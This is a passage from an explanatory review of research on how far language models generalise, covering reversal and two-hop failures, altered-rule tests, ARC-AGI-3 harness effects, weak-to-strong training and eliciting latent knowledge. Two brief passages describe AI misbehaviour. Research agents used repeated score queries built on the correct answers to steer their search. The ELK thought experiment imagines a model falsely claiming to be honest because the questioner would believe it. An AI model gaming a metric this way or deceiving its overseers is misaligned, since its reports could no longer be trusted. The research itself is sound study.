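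Much of this is explained by how models learn. To predict the words that follow a name, a model must learn to get from the name to the description, but it doesn't have to learn the reverse. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves this for a simplified transformer, showing that training on forward facts leaves the weights that would store the reverse facts at exactly zero.

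Other training methods reduce the problem, but they may not give the model a single fact that it can use in either direction. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that GLM, a model with a different training objective, got about 80% on a reversed task where Llama got 0%. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues also improved results by training models on each text both forwards and backwards, with names kept intact. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (2026), Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry examined models trained to predict missing words from both sides. Their measurements suggest that these models store "A is B" and "B is A" as separate entries. The models could answer the reversed question only if training had also required them to predict A.

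Some reversals are unfair tests, since "a whale is a mammal" does not imply that a mammal is a whale. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) therefore counts only reversals that follow from the original fact. Many reversals do, and new conclusions can depend on them. Someone looking for a treatment for Raynaud's disease has to go from viscous blood to what thins it, even if every article on the subject starts with fish oil and then describes its effect on blood.

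### Two known facts and no conclusion

A model can fail to combine two facts even when it learned both in the direction the question requires. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) taught four models, including GPT-4o, invented facts about who was married to whom and where each spouse was born. The training included 450 worked examples of two-hop questions, which asked where someone's spouse was born, and the test used 243 other couples. The models recalled the single facts almost perfectly and answered the two-hop questions well with a chain of thought. They did no better than chance when they had to answer immediately.

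The researchers first called this "the two-hop curse", but later experiments found exceptions. Llama 3 8B could answer some of these questions when the two facts appeared in the same training document or in the prompt. It also got about 20% right when one fact was invented and the other came from pretraining. For example, after learning that an invented person's favourite programming language was Scala, it could sometimes immediately name the creator of that person's favourite language.

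Balesni and colleagues suspect that a network learns to represent the bridge as an output, in a form that it can't use to start another lookup. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found support for this in a small transformer trained on artificial facts. The lower layers found the bridge, but the upper layers could use it only if the second fact had been the second step of some two-hop example in training. Otherwise, the upper layers had learned only to output an answer that the lower layers had found. When the researchers sent the result through the same layers a second time, the network could also combine facts that had appeared only on their own in training.

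In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion with biographies of 100,000 invented people. Their models got up to 97% of single facts right but only about 1% of two-hop questions. The researchers then added text that combined facts about some of the people, in nine formats. The best format raised the score on new two-hop questions about those people to 76%, but no format raised it above 2% for people whose facts had appeared only separately.

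This condition may account for the mixed results elsewhere. A well-known fact, such as who created Scala, appears in many contexts in pretraining text, while an invented fact appears in only one. In the fictional world, many of the tested facts had probably also appeared in two-hop training examples. If this explanation is right, silent combination works worst for pairs of obscure findings, the pairs most likely to yield something new. However, Karmim and colleagues used models with under a billion weights, and Balesni and colleagues found signs that larger models do better.

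*Physics of Language Models* (2026) found that scale alone did little to help models answer two-hop questions about birth years, even when the prompt contained all the necessary facts. It tested models with up to eight billion weights, trained on up to a trillion tokens. The largest transformers scored about 50%, where guessing would score 33%, and they lost most of their advantage over guessing when 500 tokens of unrelated text surrounded the facts. Many of today's strongest models train on far more text and reason in writing before they answer, so they can usually avoid this problem once someone asks the question.

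Making a discovery is harder than answering a two-hop test question, because often nobody has asked the question. The test question names both links and leaves the model to follow them, whereas Swanson had to notice that articles on fish oil were relevant to articles on Raynaud's disease. Even the 54,500 facts of the fictional world form about 1.5 billion pairs, nearly all of them useless. If models combined facts during training, they might mention connections like Swanson's unprompted, but if they need a chain of thought to do it, someone must first give them a reason to consider the two facts together.

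Generalisation can therefore find answers scattered across different sources, and it is the only one of the three modes that can produce a conclusion not found in any of them. It can also suggest a hypothesis for a question that an experiment must settle, as Swanson's work did, or solve a checkable open problem when different people already know the missing steps. It can suggest a new position on a question that has no accepted way to check an answer, such as the moral weight of fish, but nobody could show that the position was right.

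### New skills

Two of Cunningham's mechanisms have no counterpart among the three modes. Different priors could let a model find a pattern that no source had described, as the orbit models did when they fitted ellipses to positions alone. Tacit knowledge could let a model produce things that people can judge but not produce themselves. In Cunningham's example, a model was trained on human ratings of summaries, and people preferred its summaries to human-written ones 70% of the time. He adds that the human writers may not have been trying to write what the raters wanted.

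Abreu and colleagues' framework does not cover what they call skill discovery. Their models reached new conclusions without having to invent a method, because the training data contained up to 80,000 examples of joining one fact to another. Some open problems may need only known methods applied to an unusual combination of facts, but others need a method that nobody has used. The experiments on denoising, selection and generalisation give no evidence that imitation can supply such a method.

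## How far from its training examples does a model's skill hold?

A question can differ from a model's training examples in the facts it combines, but it can also change the usual rules, take many more steps or call for a different method. Researchers can test each difference separately by changing one feature of a task that a model does well and measuring how far its score falls.

| What changes | Familiar task | Test task |
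|---|---|---|
| Rules | Adding numbers in base 10 | Adding numbers in base 9 |
| Surface details | A word problem about Ann's 12 apples | The same problem about Omar's 17 pens |
| Length | Multiplying three-digit numbers | Multiplying five-digit numbers |
| Combination | Finding the common factors of two numbers, and factorising a polynomial | Finding the common factors of two polynomials |
| Method | Counting by listing every case | Counting when the list would be far too long |

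People know the answers to all these questions, since otherwise nobody could mark them. The tests can therefore show that a skill fails well within the range of human knowledge, but a good score doesn't show that the skill would hold beyond it.

### Familiar tasks under different rules

In ordinary arithmetic, 14 + 27 = 41. In base 9, which uses the digits 0 to 8 and carries at nine instead of ten, 14 + 27 = 42. Someone who understands carrying can work out both, but memorising ordinary sums helps only with the first. In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) tested four language models on eleven tasks with altered rules like these. When GPT-4, the best of the models, reasoned step by step, it got 98.2% of two-digit sums right in base 10 but only 38.6% in base 9.

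GPT-4 might have misunderstood the instructions, so the researchers asked it which number follows a given number in base 9. It got 90% of these right, so misunderstanding probably explains little of the drop. It also did better in base 8 (60.2%) and base 16 (74.0%), which programmers often use, than in base 9. The pattern was similar in other tasks. When the researchers described a version of Python that numbers list items from 1 instead of 0, GPT-4's accuracy at predicting a program's output fell from 73.5% to 24.8%.

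Sixteen worked examples in the prompt raised the base 9 score to 88.4%, which suggests that the model could do much more than it had shown with the plain instruction. But the base 10 score was still higher, at 99.9%, and the improvement was levelling off. Wu and colleagues conclude that the same model can both reason and recite.

GPT-4 is now several generations old, but the test's design has two problems that a newer model wouldn't fix. Base 9 may be slightly harder than base 10, which would exaggerate the drop. Base 9 also appears in many textbooks, so the drop could be larger for rules that are absent from a model's training data.

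### The same problem with different details

A model that understands a problem should solve it equally well whether it concerns apples or pens. In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues turned 100 questions from GSM8K, a popular collection of school arithmetic problems, into templates with blanks for the names and numbers. They filled in each template 50 times, which made 50 sets of 100 questions, and tested 25 models on them. One small model, Gemma2-9B, scored over 12 percentage points higher on its best set than on its worst, although both required the same reasoning. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names did. For GPT-4o, one of the stronger models, the average drop from the original questions was negligible.

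Mirzadeh and colleagues then added a clause that seemed relevant but did not affect the answer. A question about how many pens a shop has might mention that three of them cost more last year. Scores fell by up to 65%, and showing the models examples with similar distractions did not fix this. The researchers suggest that the models had trained on problems in which every number mattered, and had learned to use them all.

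This weakness matters more for unanswered questions than for school arithmetic. The person who sets a school problem has already decided which facts to include, but nobody yet knows which facts are relevant to an unanswered question.

### Longer problems

Long multiplication uses the same few operations however many digits the numbers have. In *Faith and Fate* (2023), Dziri, Lu and colleagues represented such calculations as networks of steps and measured their depth, the longest chain of steps that each depend on the previous one. GPT-4 multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly 59% of the time. The researchers also fine-tuned the older GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplications. It became almost perfect at problems of the sizes it had practised, but failed on deeper ones, even when its training examples included every intermediate step. Training it for far longer did not help.

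Some of the wrong answers were partly right, because parts of a product are easy to get without doing the whole calculation. The last digit of 347 × 286 must be 2, since 7 × 6 = 42. A model can learn this shortcut from examples and appear to be multiplying.

Two years later, developers had trained models to write long chains of thought and correct themselves. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested several of these reasoning models on puzzles, including the Tower of Hanoi. The player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, using a third peg when needed and never putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With $n$ discs this takes at least $2^n - 1$ moves, so 5 discs need 31 and 8 discs need 255.

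Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved nearly all the puzzles with five discs, but the models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight. As the puzzles approached this point, the models wrote less reasoning even though the puzzles were getting harder. Giving them the procedure for solving the puzzle made almost no difference.

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, replied that the experiment was at fault. At about ten tokens per move, a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for the moves of only 12 or 13 discs, and models sometimes wrote that they were stopping to keep the answer short. The researchers had also marked models wrong for failing to ferry six or more pairs of actors and agents across a river in a boat for three, a puzzle that has no solution. In a small trial, Lawsen asked several models for a program that would print the moves for 15 discs, and nearly all the programs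 worked.

In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues removed the impossible river crossings and the towers with more than 12 discs, but the collapse remained. The solution for eight discs takes only about 2,550 tokens by Lawsen's own estimate, and the models typically made an illegal or wrong move after about 40 moves rather than stopping early. DeepSeek-R1 also failed at eight discs at temperature zero, so random sampling was not the main cause. In the river puzzle, most models already failed with three pairs, which need just 11 moves.

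Lawsen's objections therefore invalidate the results only for the largest puzzles. The working programs show that a model can write out a general procedure that it can't reliably carry out step by step. This limitation hardly matters if the model can run the program. However, programs for the Tower of Hanoi are common on the web, so the models may have simply recalled one. An unsolved problem has no published procedure, and neither side tested whether the models could invent one.

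### New combinations and new methods

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch on letter puzzles so that they could control exactly what the models had seen. One operation replaces each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet, so APPLE becomes NCCYR. Another moves the first letter to the end, so APPLE becomes PPLEA. Applying two operations in a row gives four combinations. A model trained on three of them solved 100% of new puzzles of those kinds, but only 0.01% of puzzles that used the fourth. On the fourth kind, its written steps were correct but its final answers were almost always wrong.

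Models trained on the two operations in one order and tested on the reverse order wrote the wrong steps but always gave the right answer. Replacing letters and then moving them gives the same result as moving them first, so a model could follow the order it was trained on and still be right. Correct answers and sound reasoning are therefore poor evidence of each other.

Zhao and colleagues also prove a general result about the gap between training and test performance. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

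$$R_{\text{test}} \le \hat R_{\text{train}} + 2B\Delta + B\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

Here $\hat R_{\text{train}}$ is the average loss on $n$ training examples, $R_{\text{test}}$ is the expected loss on test questions, and $B$ is the largest possible loss on one question. $\Delta$ measures how different the two mixes of questions are, from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they have nothing in common. When $\Delta$ is 1, the right-hand side is at least $2B$, twice the largest possible loss, so the inequality allows any result from perfection to total failure. The inequality guarantees good results close to the training data but does not predict bad results far from it, and the evidence for those bad results comes from the experiments.

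A small model with three recipes to learn may have little reason to discover a general rule for combining operations, whereas Abreu and colleagues' model learned to join facts from many thousands of examples. Zhao and colleagues found similar failures in models with up to three billion weights, and in Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 14B after fine-tuning them on the puzzles, so small size doesn't explain the failures. The fine-tuning was just as narrow, though, so narrow training still could. Zhao and colleagues also found that adding about 0.015% of examples of the missing kind was enough for a model to learn it quickly, which makes a gap like this easy to close when somebody can supply the examples.

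*OMEGA* (Sun, Hu and colleagues, 2025) used mathematics problems to separate three kinds of generalisation. Exploratory problems are harder versions of a familiar type, compositional problems combine two skills that a model has practised separately, and transformative problems need a different approach. An example of a transformative problem is counting the five-letter words that use only A, B and C, with each letter appearing at most four times. You could list every possible split between the letters and count the arrangements of each, but it is much quicker to take all 3⁵ = 243 words and subtract AAAAA, BBBBB and CCCCC, which leaves 240.

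The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with seven billion weights, by reinforcement learning on 1,000 problems for each test. The results differed sharply:

- Exploratory: on logic puzzles, accuracy rose by 61 percentage points at the practised difficulty and by 53 points on harder puzzles. In geometry the gains were 31 and 8 points.
- Compositional: the model improved at the separate skills, but the improvement rarely carried over to problems that needed both.
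- Transformative: accuracy stayed near zero in most cases. On one type of matrix problem, the model had done fairly well before training and did worse afterwards.

The last result suggests that practising one method can make a model less likely to try another. But the model was small and had little training, and whether more reinforcement learning would overcome the limit is a separate dispute. A "transformative" problem is also new only relative to those 1,000 examples. The researchers knew the shortcut, and the model may have read about it during pretraining, so even a perfect score would not show that a model could invent a method.

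Sun and colleagues also tested four leading models from early 2025 without further training. The models' accuracy fell from near perfect on the easiest problems to near zero on the hardest, and for one type of counting problem, 32 attempts produced no correct answer at the highest difficulty. On matrix problems that DeepSeek-R1 got wrong, it spent about 65% of its reasoning on calculation at the easiest level and less than 40% at the hardest. Its calculations were more accurate at the harder levels, but it guessed more. A model can apparently fail on long problems because it stops applying the method, as well as because it has more chances to make a mistake.

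### Games without instructions

The ARC-AGI tests began in 2019. Their designers try to make every task unfamiliar, rather than changing a familiar task by a measured amount. In the first two versions, the test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that the winner of the 2024 competition scored 55.5% on version 1, and the winner of the 2025 competition scored 24% on the harder version 2, both with limited computing power.

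*Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (2025) objects that these puzzles all share a very specific structure, in which the one correct solution follows from the simplest rule that fits. A program could become good at finding such rules without being good at unfamiliar problems in general.

Version 3 replaced the grids with small interactive games. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), players get no instructions or stated objective, so they must experiment to learn what their actions do and what counts as winning. The designers chose games that people can complete.

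In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored either 62.7% or 99.9% on these games, depending on the harness. A harness is the software that passes the state of the game to the model, carries out its moves and controls what it remembers. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, the organisation behind the tests, reports both scores. ARC Prize's Standard harness keeps only the notes a model selects to carry forward. Its Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's earlier reasoning and condenses long histories. Astra used fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels.

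OpenAI had already argued that the Standard harness understates its models' abilities. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, scored about three times as high when it could keep its reasoning and condense its history. The technology news site TNW credited the harness instead in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, pointing out that widely shared comparisons put Astra's score with the adapter (99.9%) next to Sol's score without it (7.8%). With the adapter, Astra scored 96.7% even with its reasoning effort set to none, 34 points more than at maximum effort in the Standard harness. Strands Agents, which makes its own harness, claims to have raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30.16% to 99.95%.

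The choice of harness strongly affects which model looks best. It matters less for generalisation because the adapter, as ARC Prize describes it, improves the model's memory of its own work without adding information about the games. Even the lower score means that Astra worked out the rules and goals of many unfamiliar games, which counts against any claim that language models can handle only tasks they have practised. However, few open problems give feedback as quickly as these games, in which a player can try a move and see the result at once. People had also already shown that every game could be won.

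### What has the model already seen?

All these tests depend on knowing what is new to the model. If a test question and its answer were in the training data, a high score may reflect memory, a problem known as contamination. Mirzadeh and colleagues found signs of it in GSM8K. Of their 25 models, 21 did better on the original questions than on typical rewritten versions, often by more than a standard deviation. Shojaee and colleagues found another sign in the AIME, an American mathematics competition. People did better on the 2025 exam than on the 2024 exam, but the models did worse on the newer one, which had been online for less time.

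Neither comparison proves that the models had memorised answers, and outsiders can rarely check because companies seldom publish their training data. In MIT's *Reasoning skills of large language models are often overestimated* (2024), the computer scientist Hao Peng says that even open models' training data is increasingly difficult to understand. Researchers can avoid the problem by writing new questions, inventing artificial puzzles or keeping the test secret, but these precautions keep answers out of the training data more reliably than methods for finding them. For example, a preview of ARC-AGI-3 appeared in July 2025, so developers could have trained later models on similar games without seeing the secret ones.

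Open problems are useful for testing generalisation because a model can't have memorised a solution that nobody has found. Researchers must still check that the solution isn't in a forgotten paper, and a correct solution may use a method from another field that was in the model's training data.

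## Can a model learn to answer hard questions from easy or faulty answers?

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on example answers, called labels. If nobody can answer a question, nobody can label it correctly, but developers have two possible substitutes. They can label easier questions correctly and hope that the skill carries over to hard ones (easy-to-hard generalisation). They can also label the hard questions as well as possible, mistakes included, and hope that the model does better than its labels. Weak-to-strong generalisation occurs when a stronger model outperforms the weaker supervisor whose labels it was trained on.

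For example, a schoolteacher who wanted to train a model in university physics could write correct answers to school questions, or attempt the university questions and get a third of them wrong.

### A weak teacher and a strong student

The idea of weak-to-strong generalisation comes from OpenAI, where Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, used small language models to stand in for people and large ones to stand in for a superhuman model. They trained three models for each comparison:

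- The weak supervisor is a small model fine-tuned on correct labels, which then labels new examples with its own answers.
- The student is a large model fine-tuned on the supervisor's labels.
- The ceiling is another copy of the large model, fine-tuned on correct labels.

They measured success by the performance gap recovered (PGR):

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{weak}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{weak}}$$

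If the weak supervisor gets 60% of test questions right, the student 72% and the ceiling 80%, the PGR is (72 − 60) / (80 − 60) = 0.6. A PGR of 0 means the student does no better than its supervisor, and 1 means it does as well as it would have if trained on correct labels. The PGR doesn't show how large the gap between supervisor and ceiling was. A student with 61.2% would also score 0.6 if the ceiling were 62%.

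The largest model in the experiments used about ten million times as much computing power in pretraining as the smallest. The results depended heavily on the task.

| Task | What the model had to do | PGR after ordinary fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Language | Answer yes-or-no questions from 22 collections, on subjects such as ethics and common sense | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors, and often over 50% for the largest students |
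| Chess | Find the best first move in a puzzle | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, but sometimes over 40% when teacher and student were closer in size |
| Reward modelling | Predict which of two chatbot replies a person preferred | Usually about 10%, and almost never over 20% |

Students outperformed their supervisors in nearly every combination, but the poor result on reward modelling is a problem because developers use reward models to train chat assistants. Burns and colleagues conclude that ordinary training on human feedback will probably work badly for superhuman models.

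They improved each result with a different method. For language tasks, they changed the loss so that the student no longer had to agree fully with its teacher. The new training target mixed the teacher's label with the student's own answer, rounded to 0 or 1:

$$\text{target} = (1-\alpha)\times\text{teacher} + \alpha\times\text{student}$$

For the largest students, α, the weight on the student's own answer, rose to 0.75 early in training. If the teacher gives a statement a 0.3 probability of being true and the student judges it true, the target is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825, so the student can keep its answer. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, this "confidence loss" raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%. However, the method rounded the student's answers to true or false on the assumption that half of the statements in each batch were true. That was about right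 because the researchers had balanced the data, but nobody knows the proportion for a set of unsolved questions.

In chess, using a series of increasingly large models, each of which labelled examples for the next, helped. In reward modelling, first training the student to predict the text of the conversations, without the human preferences, raised the PGR by 10 to 20 percentage points. None of the methods worked on every task.

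### Why a student may ignore its teacher's errors

Fine-tuning rewards the student for reproducing all its teacher's labels, including the wrong ones, yet the student can do better than its teacher. Burns and colleagues suggest that the student already has the relevant knowledge from pretraining, and that the labels only elicit this knowledge by indicating which task to apply it to.

The kind of error also matters. Suppose a teacher gets 30% of true-or-false questions wrong, and its errors follow no pattern. A capable student with plenty of examples can't predict which labels are wrong, so its loss is lowest when it gives the right answer a probability of 0.7 every time. If it then picks the more probable answer, it gets every question right. This is the same effect as outvoting other people's mistakes, but across many similar questions instead of many people. But if the teacher wrongly answers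 every question containing the word "not", the student can lower its loss by learning to make the same errors.

Burns and colleagues tested this with school science questions. In one version, they built the teacher from part of the student's own internal features, so that the student could reproduce the teacher's judgments exactly. The student improved very little on this teacher. When they replaced the teacher's errors with the same number of random ones, the student became much more accurate than its labels. In a more extreme test across their language tasks, they added the teacher's label to every question, so the student could copy it. The average PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002, and it reached only 0.046 with the confidence loss.

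In the main experiments, larger students copied fewer of their teachers' errors than smaller ones did. But when the gap between student and teacher was large, the student often improved at first and then got worse as it learned the teacher's mistakes. On language tasks, stopping at the best moment would have added about 15 percentage points to the PGR, but the researchers could find that moment only by using the correct answers.

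Theorists have since reproduced this pattern in much simpler networks. Oh, Song and Yun (2025), in *From Linear to Nonlinear*, found that a student with plenty of data corrects its teacher's labels early in training but can lose this improvement if training continues. Other explanations rely on the student having more capacity than its teacher, or a stronger penalty against complicated solutions. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) considers a student without either advantage, and notes that a limited number of examples can still prevent it from copying the teacher exactly.

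In some of these models, the student can improve greatly on its teacher. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) describes conditions in which the student's error shrinks as the square of the teacher's, so that cutting the teacher's error to a tenth cuts the student's to about a hundredth. It also describes conditions in which there is no improvement. *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) distinguishes a teacher's random errors, which the student can filter out, from what the teacher can't represent, which also limits the student. If the same holds for language models, a model trained on human labels could more easily learn to avoid people's random mistakes than learn an idea that people lack.

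Disagreement between a student and its teacher could help show whether the student has surpassed the teacher when the correct answers are unknown. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, the student's error is lower than the teacher's by at least the amount they disagree. If the teacher's error is 9 and the disagreement is 4 on the same scale, the student's error is at most 5. Xu, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, connect the gain to disagreement with fewer assumptions. But a student can also disagree because it has made new mistakes, and on unsolved questions it would be hard to show that the assumptions hold.

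### Better methods, and where they stop working

The research group EleutherAI tried to improve on OpenAI's methods with several variants, but only a version of the confidence loss showed possible signs of a consistent benefit.

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave the problem to nine AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.6. The agents proposed methods, ran experiments and shared their findings on how to train a model with four billion weights using labels from a model with half a billion. Two human researchers had spent seven days tuning earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23 at predicting which chatbot replies people preferred. The agents reached 0.97 in five more days. Their work cost about $18,000, according to Anthropic, which makes Claude.

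Most of the agents' ideas were simple and intuitive, but the researchers describe a few as "alien", including one that reached 0.75. This method used the strong model's internal representations to find similar examples, and favoured labels that agreed with those of similar examples. It then discarded the half of the examples that fitted worst and trained the student on the rest. This should remove isolated mistakes, but a group of similar examples with the same wrong label might well survive.

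The methods did not always transfer to other tasks. The best one also worked on mathematics and programming, but another worked on mathematics and failed on programming, where the student's initial judgments were much less accurate. When the researchers tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4, a far larger model, the improvement was half a percentage point, too small to distinguish from noise. They suspect they had not drawn out the larger model's knowledge well enough.

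The agents also found shortcuts. In mathematics, they noticed that the most common answer to a problem was often correct, and in programming they grouped solutions by the model that had probably written them. Even on the chatbot task, they could submit predictions as often as they liked and receive a PGR score each time. Because this score was calculated from the correct answers, the agents could use it to guide their search without seeing those answers. Nobody could calculate the score for unsolved questions, so a method would have to be developed on solved questions and then transferred to unsolved ones.

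Researchers can filter out some faulty labels. *SwS* (2025) describes a student model trained by reinforcement learning on answers from a generally weaker teacher. The researchers dropped any problem on which the student and teacher consistently disagreed, and the student improved. This filter removes some wrong labels, but it also removes problems that the teacher gets right and the student always gets wrong.

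### Correct answers to easier questions

The other substitute avoids faulty labels altogether. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, gave models correct answers to easy questions and tested them on hard ones. Their main model was Llama 2, with 70 billion weights. They compared its score with that of the same model given no examples at all, and that of the model given hard examples:

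$$\text{supervision gap recovered} = \frac{\text{easy} - \text{none}}{\text{hard} - \text{none}}$$

All three scores are for the hard test questions. The lower limit is the strong model's score without help rather than a weak teacher's score, because a strong model may already contain more knowledge than a weak teacher could pass on.

On science, mathematics and general-knowledge questions, easy examples usually recovered 70% to 100% of the gap. Ten school-level examples in the prompt could be as useful for university science questions as ten university-level ones. Questions for 13-year-olds recovered 74% of the gap, and questions for 8-year-olds recovered 57%. Hase and colleagues conclude that the examples elicited knowledge the model already had, because ten such questions can't teach university physics. They also found that easy examples could be the better choice if people made more mistakes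 when labelling hard ones.

Easy examples were less useful in chess. Burns and colleagues trained models only on puzzles that people find easy. The models improved on average and on somewhat harder puzzles, but they did no better on the hardest puzzles than before training, and sometimes slightly worse.

A model's ability to judge answers may carry over to harder questions better than its ability to produce them. In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) used competition mathematics problems graded from 1 to 5 in difficulty. They trained one model to solve problems at levels 1 to 3 and another, the evaluator, to judge solutions at those levels. They then used the evaluator to score attempts at level 4 and 5 problems, without giving either model the correct answers to those problems.

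The larger solver, with 34 billion parameters, reached 52.5% accuracy across all levels when it wrote 1,024 solutions to each problem and the evaluator weighted the votes. The evaluator helped more on the harder problems. But when a solver with seven billion parameters was trained by reinforcement learning with rewards from the evaluator, most of the improvement was on easy problems.

| Solver with seven billion weights | Levels 1–3 | Levels 4–5 | All levels |
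|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 44.1% | 14.9% | 28.8% |
| After reinforcement learning | 53.8% | 16.0% | 34.0% |

The final score was slightly above the previous record of 33.0% for a comparable model trained on all levels. But the gain on the hard problems was about three more correct answers. Another training method produced exactly the same scores without any practice on hard problems. When the initial training used a different set of solutions, the score on the hard problems rose from 12.2% to 14.9%.

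"Easy" in these experiments mostly meant easy for people. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, instead used the results of more than 4,000 language models on each of six tests. They applied a formula from educational testing, in which a model of ability θ answers a question of difficulty β correctly with probability

$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta-\beta)}}$$

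A model whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering it correctly, and a model whose ability is one unit higher has a 73% chance. The resulting difficulty scores correlated only weakly with most human measures of difficulty. In one collection of competition problems, those with more steps were not harder for the models.

Kordi and colleagues sorted each test into ten levels of difficulty, fine-tuned models on a single level and tested them on the others. Improvements shrank as the tested level got further from the training level, and some models ended up worse than before the training. When researchers divide questions into "easy" and "hard" by human standards, both groups may therefore contain many questions of similar difficulty for a model. Part of the disagreement could also be due to the choice of models. Kordi and colleagues started with models already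 trained to follow instructions, so fine-tuning may have had less left to elicit than in Hase and colleagues' main model, which was a base model.

### When the hard answers are really unknown

In all these experiments, somebody knew the correct answers to the hard questions, and the models had probably read many of those answers, or something similar, during pretraining. Eliciting an answer that people have often written down is weak evidence that labels could elicit one that nobody has written. Burns and colleagues call this problem pretraining leakage and accept that it may make their results too optimistic, because knowledge that a model has only inferred may be harder to elicit than knowledge it has read.

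They reply with an experiment on image models that had learned from unlabelled pictures. AlexNet, an older program that put 56.6% of test pictures in the right category, supplied labels for training a simple classifier on top of each of these students. One student reached 60.7%, compared with 63.7% when the labels were correct (a PGR of 58%). A stronger student reached 64.2%, compared with 74.9% (a PGR of 42%). Faulty labels can therefore elicit a distinction that a model has never seen anyone name. But people can recognise the objects in these pictures, so the experiment doesn't show that labels could elicit a distinction unknown to people.

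Burns and colleagues also point out that a superhuman model may be much better at copying its supervisor than their large models were. Their large models had no special practice at predicting small models' mistakes, whereas a language model gets a great deal of practice at predicting human ones.

Suppose astronomers train Cunningham's imaginary sky-watching model by labelling statements about Venus's future position true or false. The model could learn to judge the statements by the observation records or by what astronomers believe. Both methods fit the labels on dates when the astronomers are right, but only the second fits when they are wrong. Keeping only the dates when they are right removes the faulty labels, but the remaining labels still do not favour the records over the astronomers' beliefs.

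Hase and colleagues suggest that easy examples may lead a model to rely on an internal representation of truth that works at any level of difficulty. If so, the sky-watching model might follow the records after all. But the researchers could measure success only where people had reliable answers, and they warn that their results may not hold for unsolved scientific questions. They also couldn't rule out that their models had already seen the test questions in pretraining.

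## Can a model improve when nobody supplies correct answers?

Labels written by people can teach a model what people believe, including their mistakes. Researchers have therefore tried using signals from the model itself instead of labels.

| Signal | What it favours | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Answers that don't contradict one another | A set of false answers can be consistent |
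| Agreement | The answer that most samples share | Most samples can share a mistake |
| Confidence | Answers to which the model gives a high probability | A model can be confident and wrong |
| Self-set problems | Success on problems that the model wrote | The model may have the wrong answer to its own problem |

None of these signals measures truth. They help only if true answers tend to be more consistent, more common or more probable than false ones, which depends on what the model learned in pretraining.

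### Looking for truth inside the network

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a model that predicts what cameras and other sensors will show. Tampering can leave the picture looking normal, as when a thief puts a screen showing the diamond in front of the camera, but the model may have to represent the tampering to predict the picture. Eliciting latent knowledge means getting a model to report facts like this.

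If the model is trained to answer questions about the scene using labels from people who have watched the video, it could fit those labels in two ways, as with the astronomers' labels for Venus. It could report what the network represents as true, or it could report what a person watching the video would conclude. *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* imagines asking a model that does the latter whether it is now completely honest. The model says yes, because the questioner is most likely to believe that answer.

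A year before the weak-to-strong experiments, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to find a model's representation of truth without labels. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true. It has four steps:

1. Write each yes-or-no question with both answers, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No".
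2. Give both versions to the model and record the network's internal activity.
3. Subtract the average activity for all the "Yes" versions from each of them, and do the same for the "No" versions, so that the last word itself matters less.
4. Fit a simple formula, called a probe, that turns the activity into a probability that the version is true. Call this $p^+$ for the "Yes" version and $p^-$ for the "No" version.

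The best probe is the one with the lowest average loss:

$$L = \big[p^+ - (1-p^-)\big]^2 + \min(p^+,\,p^-)^2$$

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, and the second stops the probe from answering 0.5 to everything. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, whereas 0.5 and 0.5 give 0 + 0.25 = 0.25.

On ten collections of questions, the probes averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% when the researchers asked the models directly. Probes trained on correct labels reached 83.7%. The loss doesn't determine which of the two groups of answers is true, so the researchers used whichever choice scored higher. They also outline a way to decide without labels.

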